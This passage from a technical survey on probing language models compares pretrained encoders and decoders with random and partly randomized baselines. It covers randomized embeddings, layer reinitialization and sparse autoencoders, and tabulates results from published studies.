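| Three places away | 5.6% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 14.7% |

The layer-0 scores measure how often the probe can predict a neighbouring word from the word alone. BERT's next-word score peaked in layer 3, and its score for words two places away peaked in layer 6. These percentages probably understate the usable information, because predicting "walks" instead of "walked" counts as an error but would still help with most grammatical tasks.

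Kunz and Kuhlmann propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe learns its task using only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that researchers who claim to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this explanation, but cannot do so with any of the usual baselines. A lexical baseline contains no information about the neighbouring words. A random contextual layer includes that information, but a pretrained layer could beat it just by encoding the same information in a form that is easier for the probe to use. On this view, even a large gain over both baselines would show only that pretraining made the vectors more useful for the task.

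The objection is logically sound, but the experiment shows only that neighbours' identities are available, not that other probes rely on them. Some results are also hard to explain with neighbours alone, such as how well full ELMo labels dependencies between words that are far apart. The hypothesis is more plausible for constituents, where a small trained window of neighbours did as well as ELMo.

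Kunz and Kuhlmann included no random encoder, so their scores don't separate learned mixing from untrained mixing. *Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020), which probed for features of surrounding words rather than their identities, didn't include one either. It used five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", with words chosen so that a context-free vector scored at chance on the features of any word but its own. In GPT, an early decoder, probes recovered nothing about the subject from the tokens before it, because the architecture stops tokens from attending to later ones, whatever the weights. In BERT, the subject's number was easy to recover from every other word, but its gender was recoverable only about 75% of the time. Random mixing would pass on both features equally well unless one was more prominent in the embeddings, so the difference suggests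 that the learned weights pass on some features more than others.

Limiting a probe so that it can learn only what is easy to read does not settle how much the contextual layers add. Kunz and Kuhlmann limited a probe for dependency labels by cutting the number of training examples. With up to 1,024 examples, BERT's layer 0 beat layer 6, and layer 6 took the lead only with more. They suspect that the probe first learns simple clues, such as the word "the" marking a determiner, and that these are clearest before the model mixes in information from other words. For ELMo, the result depended even on the length of the vectors. Joining each layer-0 vector to a copy of itself adds no information, yet it put layer 0 ahead of layer 1 in the smaller training sets.

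### Words that a probe has already seen

A random encoder preserves word identity well, so it should do best when a test consists mostly of familiar words. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) checked 17 datasets commonly used for probing. They counted the test items that also occur in the training data with only one label, which a probe can solve by memorizing. These make up 89.7% of the part-of-speech items in the English Web Treebank, compared with 45% for constituents and 3.4% for relations.

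They then removed these items and compared pretrained encoders with fully random ones, using the top layer. They published the accuracies after filtering and the percentage by which filtering lowered each one, from which the original accuracies follow. These are the results for BERT with a linear probe:

| Task | Pretrained, all items | Random, all items | Gap | Pretrained, filtered | Random, filtered | Gap |
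|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Web Treebank) | 94.4 | 63.5 | 30.9 | 79.7 | 25.9 | 53.8 |
| Entities (CoNLL-2003) | 96.8 | 82.8 | 14.0 | 88.0 | 54.3 | 33.7 |
| Dependency labels (Web Treebank) | 76.0 | 46.2 | 29.8 | 69.4 | 32.6 | 36.8 |
| Constituents (OntoNotes) | 71.7 | 46.2 | 25.5 | 62.2 | 38.2 | 24.0 |
| Dependency links (Web Treebank) | 69.7 | 66.4 | 3.3 | 66.5 | 62.7 | 3.9 |

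Filtering widened the part-of-speech gap between the pretrained and random encoders by 23 points, mostly because the random encoder's score fell sharply. This fits the explanation that the probe had relied on word identity and had little other information to use when a word was new or had several possible tags. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased datasets largely explain why random and pretrained encoders had seemed so similar, and that ordinary probes are adequate once those biases are removed.

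The results only partly support that conclusion. The gap was already 31 points before filtering, so it was easy to see without it. For constituents, the gap in points even shrank slightly after filtering, although the random encoder lost a larger percentage of its score. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also contrast their gaps with the smaller ones in Voita and Titov, who probed the first layers of a random ELMo that kept its pretrained embeddings. Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomized the embeddings too and probed the top of a 12-layer stack, where blurring has built up over the most layers. Their larger gaps may therefore partly reflect the loss of pretrained embeddings and the greater depth.

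The filtered score is also debatable as a correction. Many English words have one usual tag, and a probe that learns this has learned something true about the text. The filtered test compares the encoders on unfamiliar and ambiguous words, so it better measures what the contextual layers add but gives a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary sentences.

Dependency links are an exception for a different reason. The probe decides whether two words are linked from the average of their vectors. A linear probe on an average can only add up a separate score for each word, so it can't check whether the two fit together. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises the pretrained encoder's accuracy on all items from 69.7% to 83.7% and the random encoder's from 66.4% to 76.2%. The tiny gap in the table is therefore due more to the probe than to BERT.

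### Morphology in 42 languages

*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) uses a different design, in which no target word occurs in both the training and test sets, so the probe can't rely on memorizing whole words. It covers 247 tasks in 42 languages, each with 2,000 training examples. In each task, the probe predicts one grammatical feature of one word in a sentence, such as the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday". The paper probes multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model with a larger vocabulary, and runs two random controls for each. One control keeps the pretrained embedding layer and randomizes the contextual layers, and the other randomizes the whole model.

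| Average accuracy over 247 tasks | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Pretrained embedding layer alone | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Pretrained embeddings, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Everything random | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Most frequent label | 41.0 | 41.0 |

Even with fully random models, the probe beat always guessing the most frequent label by at least 26 points, although none of the test words were in its training set. This is probably because these models split words into pieces. Multilingual BERT split the target words into 3.1 pieces on average, and the probe nearly always read the last piece, which often carries the ending. A new plural noun may end in the same piece as many plurals in the training set, and a random vector identifies that piece as well as a trained one.

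Keeping the embeddings adds 6.5 points for multilingual BERT and 4.6 for XLM-RoBERTa. The random layers appear to lower accuracy by about 7 points compared with the embedding layer alone. This architecture contribution is uncertain because the standard probe reads a weighted sum of all layers, including the embeddings, so it could in principle have ignored the random ones. Acs and colleagues also write that random models match the probes on their embedding layers, which doesn't fit the scores of 80.0 and 82.2 unless they mean randomized embeddings.

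They tested the contribution of context more directly by masking the two words before the target, the two after it, or both, and in another version by shuffling all the words. None of these changes moved the random models' accuracy by as much as one point, so the probe got almost nothing useful from untrained mixing. A random layer had helped more on ELMo, perhaps because Voita and Titov's part-of-speech probe had about a thousand times as many labelled words. The type of mixing may also matter. In an LSTM, nearby words tend to affect a word's representation more than distant ones do, whereas uniform attention weights every word in the sentence equally.

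Acs and colleagues did not use random models as their main baseline because such models rely on word identity in a way that pretrained ones don't. They preferred a small LSTM that reads the sentence character by character and learns each task from the same 2,000 examples. It averaged 85.0%, well above both random controls. The pretrained models scored only 5.4 and 6.8 points higher, so a network that can adapt to the probing data can learn much of the morphology from that data alone.

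### Decoder models

All of these controls used encoders from 2018 to 2020. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested a decoder, comparing the small version of GPT-2 with a copy whose weights were all random. With a hidden-layer probe, part-of-speech accuracy was 94.0% for the pretrained model and 47.9% for the random one, against 12.6% for always choosing the most frequent tag. On coreference, the random model scored 78.3%, the same as always choosing the most frequent label, while the pretrained model scored 87.1%.

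They also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task with fixed random tags:

| Model | Probe | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | Hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 | Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 |
| Random GPT-2 | Hidden layer | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Random GPT-2 | Linear | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the random GPT-2, the probes scored only 2 to 3 points higher on real tags than on random ones, so nearly all of their accuracy can come from recognizing words. They also recognized words less well than the probes on the pretrained model, as one would expect if random blocks blur word identity, although the random embeddings may have contributed. Li and colleagues also conclude that accuracy on the control task's random tags doesn't depend on the probe alone, because the same probe's score changed by up to 24 points with the vectors it received.

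Neither of the decoder experiments from 2025 and 2026 repeats the neighbouring-word test or filters out memorized words. The Pythia experiment tests a property of place names that needs little context, and Griffiths and Musolesi put their random blocks on top of embeddings they had trained for the task.

Giorlandino and Goldt's theory gives a reason to expect results to vary with a token's position in the text. The first token in a decoder attends only to itself, and the next few average over only a few tokens, so the sequence as a whole doesn't collapse. But in a long text, the later tokens all average over nearly the same words and can become almost identical. Many probes on current models read the last token of a long prompt, where a random copy's representations are likely to be least distinct, making the copy easiest to beat.

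## What happens when the embeddings are randomized instead?

The reverse hybrid, cell A(0, 1, 1) of the grid, combines random embeddings with pretrained contextual layers. It seems to test directly what those layers contribute on their own. If a probe on this model still tags words well, its accuracy can't come from anything pretraining stored in the embeddings.

A high score would support that conclusion, but a low score is hard to interpret because of the mismatch problem. Pretraining adjusted the contextual layers to one particular table of embeddings, so a probe could fail just because the layers weren't trained with the random ones, even if the layers contain the structure the researcher is looking for.

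### How unfamiliar vectors can hide a learned rule

Most transformers split attention into parallel computations called heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Suppose one head attends to possessives and articles, which would help a probe recognize "walk" as a noun in "Their walk home". The head can do this if pretraining has given the embeddings of such words a large component along a shared direction, and if the head scores each token by that component.

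Suppose every embedding has 768 dimensions and length 10, and the embedding of "their" has a component of 4 along the head's direction. If random vectors of the same length replace the embeddings, each has a component of only about 10/√768, or 0.36, along any given direction.

| Token | Score, pretrained embedding | Attention weight | Score, random embedding | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
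| their | 4 | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| walk | 0 | 0.02 | −0.3 | 0.23 |
| home | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.31 |

The head passes on almost nothing but "their" when the embeddings are pretrained, but it blends all three words when they are random, much as an untrained head would. Its weights are the same in both cases, so restoring the pretrained embeddings would restore its behaviour. Later layers also receive unfamiliar input, because that input includes this head's output.

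Random contextual layers don't have this problem, because they were never trained to fit any embeddings. The mismatch therefore affects only one of the two hybrids, and it appears in the grid as an interaction between E and C.

Some learned operations may still work when the embeddings are random. A head that attends to the previous token can rely on position, and a head that copies a word from elsewhere in the sentence may not depend on which word it is. If A(0, 1, 1) exceeds A(0, 1, 0), where the contextual layers are random too, the learned layers add accuracy that doesn't depend on the original embeddings.

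### Fixed vectors, shuffled vectors and fresh noise

The most common way to randomize an embedding table is to draw one random vector per vocabulary entry and keep it fixed. "Walk" then has the same vector in every sentence, so a probe can still recognize it, but related words such as "walk" and "stroll" no longer have similar vectors.

Another method is to shuffle the rows of the pretrained table, so that "walk" might receive the vector for "lamp". Drawing a new random vector each time a token occurs is much more destructive. The two copies of "the" in "the dog bit the child" then have unrelated vectors, so no layer or probe can identify them as the same word.

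| Replacement | Same vector at every occurrence? | Do related words have similar vectors? | Vectors from the pretrained table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random vectors | Yes | No | No |
| Shuffled rows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fresh noise | No | No | No |

Fixed random vectors and shuffled rows remove the same information about words, so a difference between their scores indicates how much the vectors' unfamiliarity matters. Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) made this comparison in *Oolong* with RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on each task in GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, and measured its performance. Both replacements caused large losses, but shuffling did significantly less damage than new random vectors. The contextual layers evidently worked better with vectors of a familiar kind, even when these belonged to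 the wrong words.

That advantage disappeared when Wu and colleagues first continued pretraining on 15 million tokens of text, about 0.45% of the original amount. Neither version recovered from its losses, although the model adapted fairly well to changes in word order. Two other transformers gave consistent results.

These scores are from fine-tuned models, so they can't go in the grid. But they suggest that the mismatch is hard to undo even when training can adjust the model to its new embeddings, which isn't possible in a probing experiment with frozen weights.

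Random vectors drawn separately for each example are mainly useful for measuring chance-level performance, because they contain no information about words. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) put this noise directly into the probe instead of the model. Each of 3,561 training examples and 1,527 test examples kept its label but received a random vector with the same variance as BERT's. The probe could learn how common each label was, but it couldn't recognize a word it had seen before. This kind of control can't separate the contributions of a model's parts.

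### The closest experiment to a plain reverse hybrid

No published probing study appears to have combined fixed random embeddings with frozen pretrained layers and trained a classifier on the resulting vectors. The closest experiment tested factual knowledge with prompts instead of a classifier.

In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether its top prediction was correct. They replaced the words around the name with a few vectors trained on other facts of the same kind, with BERT's weights frozen. These vectors play a similar role to a probe's weights, but BERT's own output layer produces the answer.

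They repeated the procedure on a BERT with random embeddings and on a fully random one. Randomizing the embeddings also randomized the output layer, because BERT uses the same table for both. The two scores for random models below are averages of the published results for 41 relations, such as place of birth.

| Method | Facts predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 48.6% |
| Random embeddings, pretrained layers | 20.3% |
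| Fully random BERT | 16.6% |
| Most frequent answer in the training data | 17.3% |
| Word counts from the names (no neural network) | 24.6% |

The reverse hybrid beat the fully random model by only 3.7 points and did worse than the word counts. Pretraining may still have stored many facts in the contextual layers, because a layer that learned to associate Dante with Florence can't make that association if it receives an unfamiliar vector for "Dante".

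Two of the 41 relations account for half of the reverse hybrid's total advantage over the fully random model. It scored 45.8% against 2.2% on "member of", and 42.8% against 9.6% on "applies to jurisdiction". Names containing "football" often belong to members of FIFA, and the title "Governor of Tasmania" contains the jurisdiction. To use either pattern, the model must pass on a word's identity but need not have learned its meaning.

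When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the models instead of training prompts, accuracy on jurisdictions rose to 54.9% with pretrained layers and random embeddings, but only to 9.7% when the whole model started out random. For "named after", where the answer is also often part of the name, as with Milwaukee's airport, the scores were 50.8% and 1.6%. These results suggest that pretraining gives the layers a general ability to copy words that still works with new embeddings. Pretrained layers may also simply make training work better, as Zhong and colleagues note that a fully random model is harder to optimize.

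### Sparse autoencoders on random Pythia models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of randomizing Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders instead of measuring probe accuracy. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. The collection had 64 times as many features as the vector had dimensions, and the autoencoder could use only 32 of them at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a recognizable concept.

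To test this, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. They gave a language model texts in which a feature was active, and it wrote an explanation of the feature. The model then used that explanation to classify whether highlighted words in other examples activated the feature. A high score means that the explanation predicts when the feature is active.

They used five versions of each Pythia model:

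| Version | Embeddings | Contextual weights | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Pretrained | Pretrained | A(1, 1, 1) |
| Redrawn, excluding embeddings | Pretrained | Moment-matched redraw | A(1, 1, 0) |
| Redrawn, including embeddings | Moment-matched redraw | Moment-matched redraw | A(0, 1, 0) |
| Step 0 | Original starting values | Original starting values | A(0, 1, 0) |
| Control | Fresh noise at every occurrence | Pretrained | None |

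P is 1 throughout because Pythia's positional encoding is a fixed rotation. The step-0 model is the published checkpoint from before the first training update.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the explanation scores for the trained version and the three fully or partly random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, but their gap with the trained version narrowed as model size increased. The random versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control in how well the autoencoders reconstructed their vectors. Both redrawn versions resembled the trained model more than step 0 did, perhaps because the redraw preserves the typical size of the trained weights.

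The features themselves were less alike. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later features respond to meaning. In the random models it stayed low, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. One feature of the step-0 model was active on "trainers" whether the word referred to tennis coaches or running shoes. A feature in a model with redrawn embeddings responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such features are easy to explain, so they raise the average score without any learned computation.

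A random layer should preserve sparse features in its input. If a vector x is a combination of a few features, x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions of the features change, but the same few entries of z are active. Heap and colleagues also found that small random feed-forward networks could make word vectors look sparser, so random layers might make the features easier to find.

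Consistent word identity also matters for probing. The version with redrawn embeddings had no pretrained weights, but each token kept one vector, and it scored far better than pretrained layers fed with fresh noise. A probe can exploit the same consistency, as it did with the random GPT-2, where nearly all the part-of-speech accuracy could come from recognizing words. The overlap between trained and random models is less likely to carry over to probing, because probes on labelled tasks often separate the two clearly, by 46 points for part of speech in GPT-2.

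The overlap may also be partly due to how autoencoders are scored. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* left the language model intact and restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. If a partly random autoencoder scores nearly as well, a high score may reveal little about the language model.

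The control's failure also doesn't show how much the contextual layers had learned. Even a model that had learned grammar perfectly couldn't recover the words from noise, which is why Heap and colleagues expected chance-level scores. Testing the learned layers would require fixed random embeddings beneath them, and none of the five versions has those.

### Training new embeddings under frozen layers

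One remedy for the mismatch is to freeze the contextual layers and train a new embedding table beneath them, so that the table can learn vectors the layers can use. Wu and colleagues mention retraining the embeddings as a known way to transfer an English model to another language.

Training the new embeddings creates a problem for probing. If they are trained on ordinary text, they acquire information about words again, and the model becomes more like the intact one. If they are trained on the probing task, they can learn part of the task themselves.

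Griffiths and Musolesi used the second approach to study semantic roles. They pretrained four decoders, with 2 to 8 blocks, on Wikipedia text. Each probing example consists of a question such as "Who took a walk?", a separator and a sentence. The probe has two learned vectors, one that scores each token as the start of the answer and one that scores each token as the end. F1 measures how much the predicted words overlap with the correct ones.

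They froze the blocks and position vectors and trained the probe together with all the token embeddings. They kept the embeddings trainable because the separator had never separated a question from a sentence in pretraining, so the model might not have been able to tell the two apart. They trained only the embeddings and probe of an untrained model as the random baseline, and fine-tuned everything as an upper comparison.

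| Parameters in the blocks | Random blocks | Pretrained blocks | Everything fine-tuned | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

The last column is their normalized score,

E = (F1_frozen − F1_random) / (F1_full − F1_random),

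where E stands for emergence, not embeddings. It is the share of the fine-tuned model's improvement over the random baseline that frozen pretrained blocks achieve. For the largest model, this is 18.6 / 39.7, or 0.47. The score falls with size even though the gain from pretraining rises from about 12 to 19 points, because the gain from fine-tuning grows faster. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that a larger model learned less about semantic roles in pretraining.

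Griffiths and Musolesi say the two frozen conditions differ only in where the transformer weights came from. However, the pretrained condition also started with pretrained token embeddings and position vectors, while the baseline started with random ones. Training could change the token embeddings in both conditions, but it may not have erased the difference. To isolate the effect of the blocks, both conditions would have to start from the same embeddings. If those embeddings were random, the pretrained condition would be a true reverse hybrid with the remedy applied.

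### When only the separator can change

A stricter version froze every token embedding except the separator's, so the embeddings had almost no opportunity to learn the task. The last two columns below compare these results with the earlier ones, in which all the embeddings were trainable.

| Parameters in the blocks | Pretrained, separator only | Random, separator only | Difference | Gain from training all embeddings, pretrained | Gain from training all embeddings, random |
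|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 23.9 | 24.4 | −0.5 | +12.5 | −0.2 |
| 3.2 million | 27.9 | 27.4 | +0.5 | +11.7 | −2.1 |
| 18.9 million | 30.5 | 27.8 | +2.7 | +13.1 | −2.3 |
| 56.7 million | 31.6 | 28.0 | +3.6 | +13.1 | −1.9 |

For the two larger models, the difference between pretrained and random is statistically significant over five runs but much smaller than the 18 to 19 points in the original comparison. Applying the emergence formula to the largest model's new scores gives about 0.10 instead of 0.47. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that the original gap came from both structure in the pretrained blocks and adaptation by the embeddings. They suspect that a single trainable token is too narrow a channel for the two smaller models.

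The last two columns make it harder to subtract the embeddings' share. Training all the embeddings added 12 to 13 points with pretrained blocks, but with random blocks it slightly lowered the score in all four models, perhaps through overfitting. So the embeddings learned something that was useful only in combination with pretrained blocks. That could be a better way to trigger knowledge of semantic roles already in the blocks, or a way to use more general operations, such as matching words in the question with words in the sentence. These scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

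Even the 3.6 points may not come entirely from the blocks. If the random condition also had random frozen token embeddings, as seems likely, the difference includes whatever the pretrained embeddings contributed. For example, the embedding of "yesterday" could help the probe answer a question that starts with "When". The missing comparison is cell A(1, 1, 0) with a trainable separator.

Griffiths and Musolesi also trained linear probes on each layer of the pretrained models before any embedding had adapted to the task. These scored 10% to 26% F1, depending on the layer and the model, but each probe had only 500 training examples, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the tables. In related probes run throughout pretraining, the embeddings stayed about 10 points below the blocks. The embeddings alone are therefore unlikely to explain the probes' success, but untrained blocks can also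 pass information from the question to the sentence. Griffiths and Musolesi compared the per-layer results with probes on the adapted model. Without matching scores for random blocks, these results can't show how much of the 10-point gap came from pretraining.

### How much can trained embeddings do by themselves?

The effect of randomizing the embeddings depends on the task. For part-of-speech tagging, an embedding table could learn each word's most frequent tag, which is correct for 89.9% of words in Zhang and Bowman's data. The residual stream would carry that information past any frozen blocks. Training the embeddings on tagging would therefore make it hard to measure what the pretrained layers add.

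Semantic roles are a better case for this method because "dog" has the same embedding whether it bites or is bitten. Griffiths and Musolesi argue that the frozen blocks must therefore compute the roles by combining information across positions. That rules out the embeddings alone as an explanation, but trained embeddings might still make random blocks combine the words in a useful way.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found that this can work remarkably well. They froze randomly initialized blocks and trained only the input embeddings, including the position vectors, and the output layer. Their main models had two blocks and 1,024 dimensions. The four tasks were addition modulo 199 (where the sum starts again from 0 at 199), retrieving the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether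 parentheses balance. These are median accuracies over ten random starts:

| Task | Only output layer trained | Only input embeddings trained | Both trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieving a value | 17.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

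Frozen random blocks can retrieve every value when the input embeddings are trained, but they look nearly useless for retrieval when only the output layer is trained, which is close to putting a linear probe on a fully random model. High accuracy after embedding training is therefore evidence that the blocks learned something in pretraining only if random blocks with equally trained embeddings do worse.

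Zhong and Andreas explain the success by what they call subspace selection. A wide random network performs many different computations, depending on where the input lies in its vector space. Training moves the embeddings into a small part of that space where the blocks compute something useful. In modular addition, the embeddings for the numbers formed circles, as they do in fully trained models. Ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 42% when the whole model was trained.

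This works only if the network is wide enough and the computation simple enough. With 16 dimensions instead of 1,024, the random model's accuracy fell to 1.3% on modular addition and 7.5% on retrieval. At 128 dimensions, it memorized only 4.5% of arbitrary answers for pairs of numbers, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained model. It also stored less per trained parameter, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88. An embedding table can easily store a fact about each word, but storing a fact about each combination of words depends much more on the blocks.

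Language fell between these extremes. On simple children's stories, a random model with 512 dimensions and about 10 million trainable parameters predicted the next token about as well as a fully trained one with 32 dimensions and 0.7 million parameters. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Models with two random blocks did better than those with four.

These limits may explain why Griffiths and Musolesi's random blocks gained nothing from trained embeddings. Their models had only 128 to 768 dimensions. Their task used natural sentences and a fixed set of annotated questions, whereas Zhong and Andreas could generate new training examples for three of their four algorithmic tasks. The low random baseline is therefore good evidence that pretrained blocks made semantic roles easier to learn under those conditions, but weaker evidence about what random blocks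 could achieve with more dimensions or data.

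## Which layers' learned weights matter?

The hybrids described so far either keep all the learned contextual weights or randomize all of them. But a model may have 12 or 32 contextual layers, and only a few of them may contain the learned weights that help a probe. To find out which, a researcher can randomize some contextual layers and keep the rest, along with the embeddings and positional encoding.

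### Three schemes for a four-layer model

Suppose a researcher trains a separate probe at each depth of a transformer with four pretrained layers, where depth 0 is the embeddings and depth 2 is the output of layer 2. The researcher can reinitialize the layers one at a time, from the top down, or from the bottom up.

| Scheme | Random layers | Depths at which accuracy can change | Pretrained layers with unfamiliar input |
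|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| One layer | 3 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| Top down | 4 | 4 | None |
| Top down | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | None |
| Top down | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | None |
| Bottom up | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Bottom up | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Bottom up | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

Information only moves upwards through the layers, so a random layer can't affect a probe below it. Every pretrained layer above the random one receives input unlike what it was trained on, which is the same mismatch that random embeddings cause. The mismatch may be milder in this case, because the residual stream still carries the pretrained embeddings past the random layer.

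The top-down scheme avoids the mismatch, but with frozen probes it adds little to ordinary layer-by-layer probing. If layers 3 and 4 have random weights, the probes at depths 0 to 2 score the same as on the intact model. The probe at depth 4 receives the intact depth-2 vectors after two rounds of random mixing, so its score should mostly follow the score at depth 2.

The easiest result to interpret comes from a probe on the random layer's own output, because the random and pretrained versions of that layer receive the same input. Here are some invented scores for a tagging probe:

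| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| Layer 2 random | 92% | 91% | 88% |

At depth 2, probe accuracy is 4 points higher with learned weights than with random ones, and 3 points higher than with no second layer. As with the whole stack, the smaller difference is the relevant gain, so layer 2 contributes 3 points.

The 8-point drop at depth 4 has at least two possible causes. Layers 3 and 4 may depend on something that layer 2 computes, or they may process the unfamiliar input poorly. In this example they made the tags harder to read, since accuracy fell from 91% to 88% between depths 2 and 4. The score at depth 4 is still useful because a layer can prepare information that a probe can't read until a later layer has processed it. Probing only at depth 2 would miss that contribution.

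### Resetting a layer and drawing new weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied similar schemes to image classifiers, randomizing layers both from the top down (cascading randomization) and one at a time. The paper tested methods for producing saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's decision. Two of the methods produced almost the same map whichever single layer was randomized, which suggests that their maps depend little on what the classifier learned.

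Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, distinguished two ways to randomize a single layer. Re-initialization resets the layer to the values it had before training, while re-randomization draws new values from the same distribution. They then measured the network's own classification error without retraining it.

In a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, replacing any one layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to the random values it had before training did serious damage only in the first layer. In many cases, the layers that tolerated resetting had barely changed during training, so the other layers had learned to work with values close to the original ones. This may be why resetting a layer does less damage than drawing new values.

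In residual networks, blocks that tolerated having their weights reset also tolerated having them replaced with new values. Zhang, Bengio and Singer suggest that the connection carrying the input past each block may dominate the block's output. When they reset one block at a time in a 152-layer network, its average error on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, rose only from 31.7% to 32.4%.

However, resetting several layers together generally hurt performance, even when resetting each one alone did little damage. Resetting one layer at a time can therefore make every layer seem unimportant even when the layers matter a great deal as a group.

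Transformers also have residual connections, but random weight values in one layer can still ruin a language model's predictions. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. Random values in layer 1 of a Llama model raised perplexity to 2,260, and disrupting the order of the weight values in a late layer of SmolLM2 raised it to 665,943. These results don't measure how much accuracy a probe would lose, because a researcher can train a new probe on the altered vectors, while the model's output layer is fixed and was trained on the original vectors.

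### Partial reinitialization of BERT

Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, applied the top-down scheme to BERT and compared the results with layerwise probing. They kept the word embeddings and the first k of BERT's 12 layers, and drew new weights for the rest from the distribution BERT had started from. Then they fine-tuned the entire model on a task, including the random layers. They did this for every k from 0 to 12, on three tasks from GLUE:

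| Task | Question | Full training set | Examples used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 500, 5,000 or 50,000 |
| QNLI | Does this paragraph answer the question? | 105,000 | 500, 5,000 or 50,000 |
| CoLA | Is this sentence linguistically acceptable? | 8,500 | 500 or 5,000 |

For the comparison, they trained a linear probe on the average of the token vectors from each layer of the intact, frozen BERT, using the full training sets. On all three tasks, the probes' accuracy was near chance for the first six layers. Yet after fine-tuning, a model with those six layers intact and the others randomized performed much better than one with all 12 layers randomized.

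Early layers can help in this way without containing the answer in a readable form. For example, an early layer might identify which words belong together, and fine-tuning could train later layers to use that information to predict whether a sentence is acceptable.

The near-chance score on sentiment is surprising, though, because a simple probe on a fully random BERT did better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. One possible reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Tamkin and colleagues list a single rate of 0.00002, which is typical for fine-tuning but small for a linear probe. If they used it for the probes too, some probes may have stopped training before they had learned to use the information available to them. That would weaken the claim that the early layers contain no readable information about the tasks, but not the finding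 that those layers' weights help fine-tuning.

The amount of fine-tuning data changed which layers seemed to matter. With 500 examples, the benefit of keeping each layer's learned weights followed the probing scores more closely than with larger datasets. With more data, the early layers generally provided more of the improvement. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn substitutes for the middle and later layers from a large dataset, but has to rely on their existing processing when the dataset is small.

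### Blocks, single layers and shuffled layers

The top-down scheme can't separate the effect of where the pretrained layers are from the effect of how many there are, because keeping a later layer always means keeping all the earlier ones. Tamkin and colleagues therefore randomized only a block of three consecutive layers, or kept only that block pretrained and randomized the rest. They fine-tuned on 5,000 examples and ran each version ten times.

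Early layers were generally more useful than later ones, but the pattern depended on the task. For QNLI, almost all of the benefit came from the first four layers. Sentiment classification performance dropped most when the middle layers were random, and for CoLA the effects were spread more evenly across layers.

Randomizing a single layer had little effect on any task, except for layer 1 on CoLA. Tamkin and colleagues offer two explanations: different layers may contain redundant information, or the pretrained layers on either side may help the random one learn. Training a probe above the random layer, without fine-tuning the model, could help decide between them. The probe should still do well if the information is redundant, provided the mismatch between the random layer and the pretrained ones isn't too severe, but badly if the random layer has to relearn its function.

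They also shuffled the order of BERT's layers without changing any weights. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the shuffled models did little better on average than randomly initialized ones. A layer's learned weights are therefore useful mainly when the layers around it are in their original order.

### Tables and text

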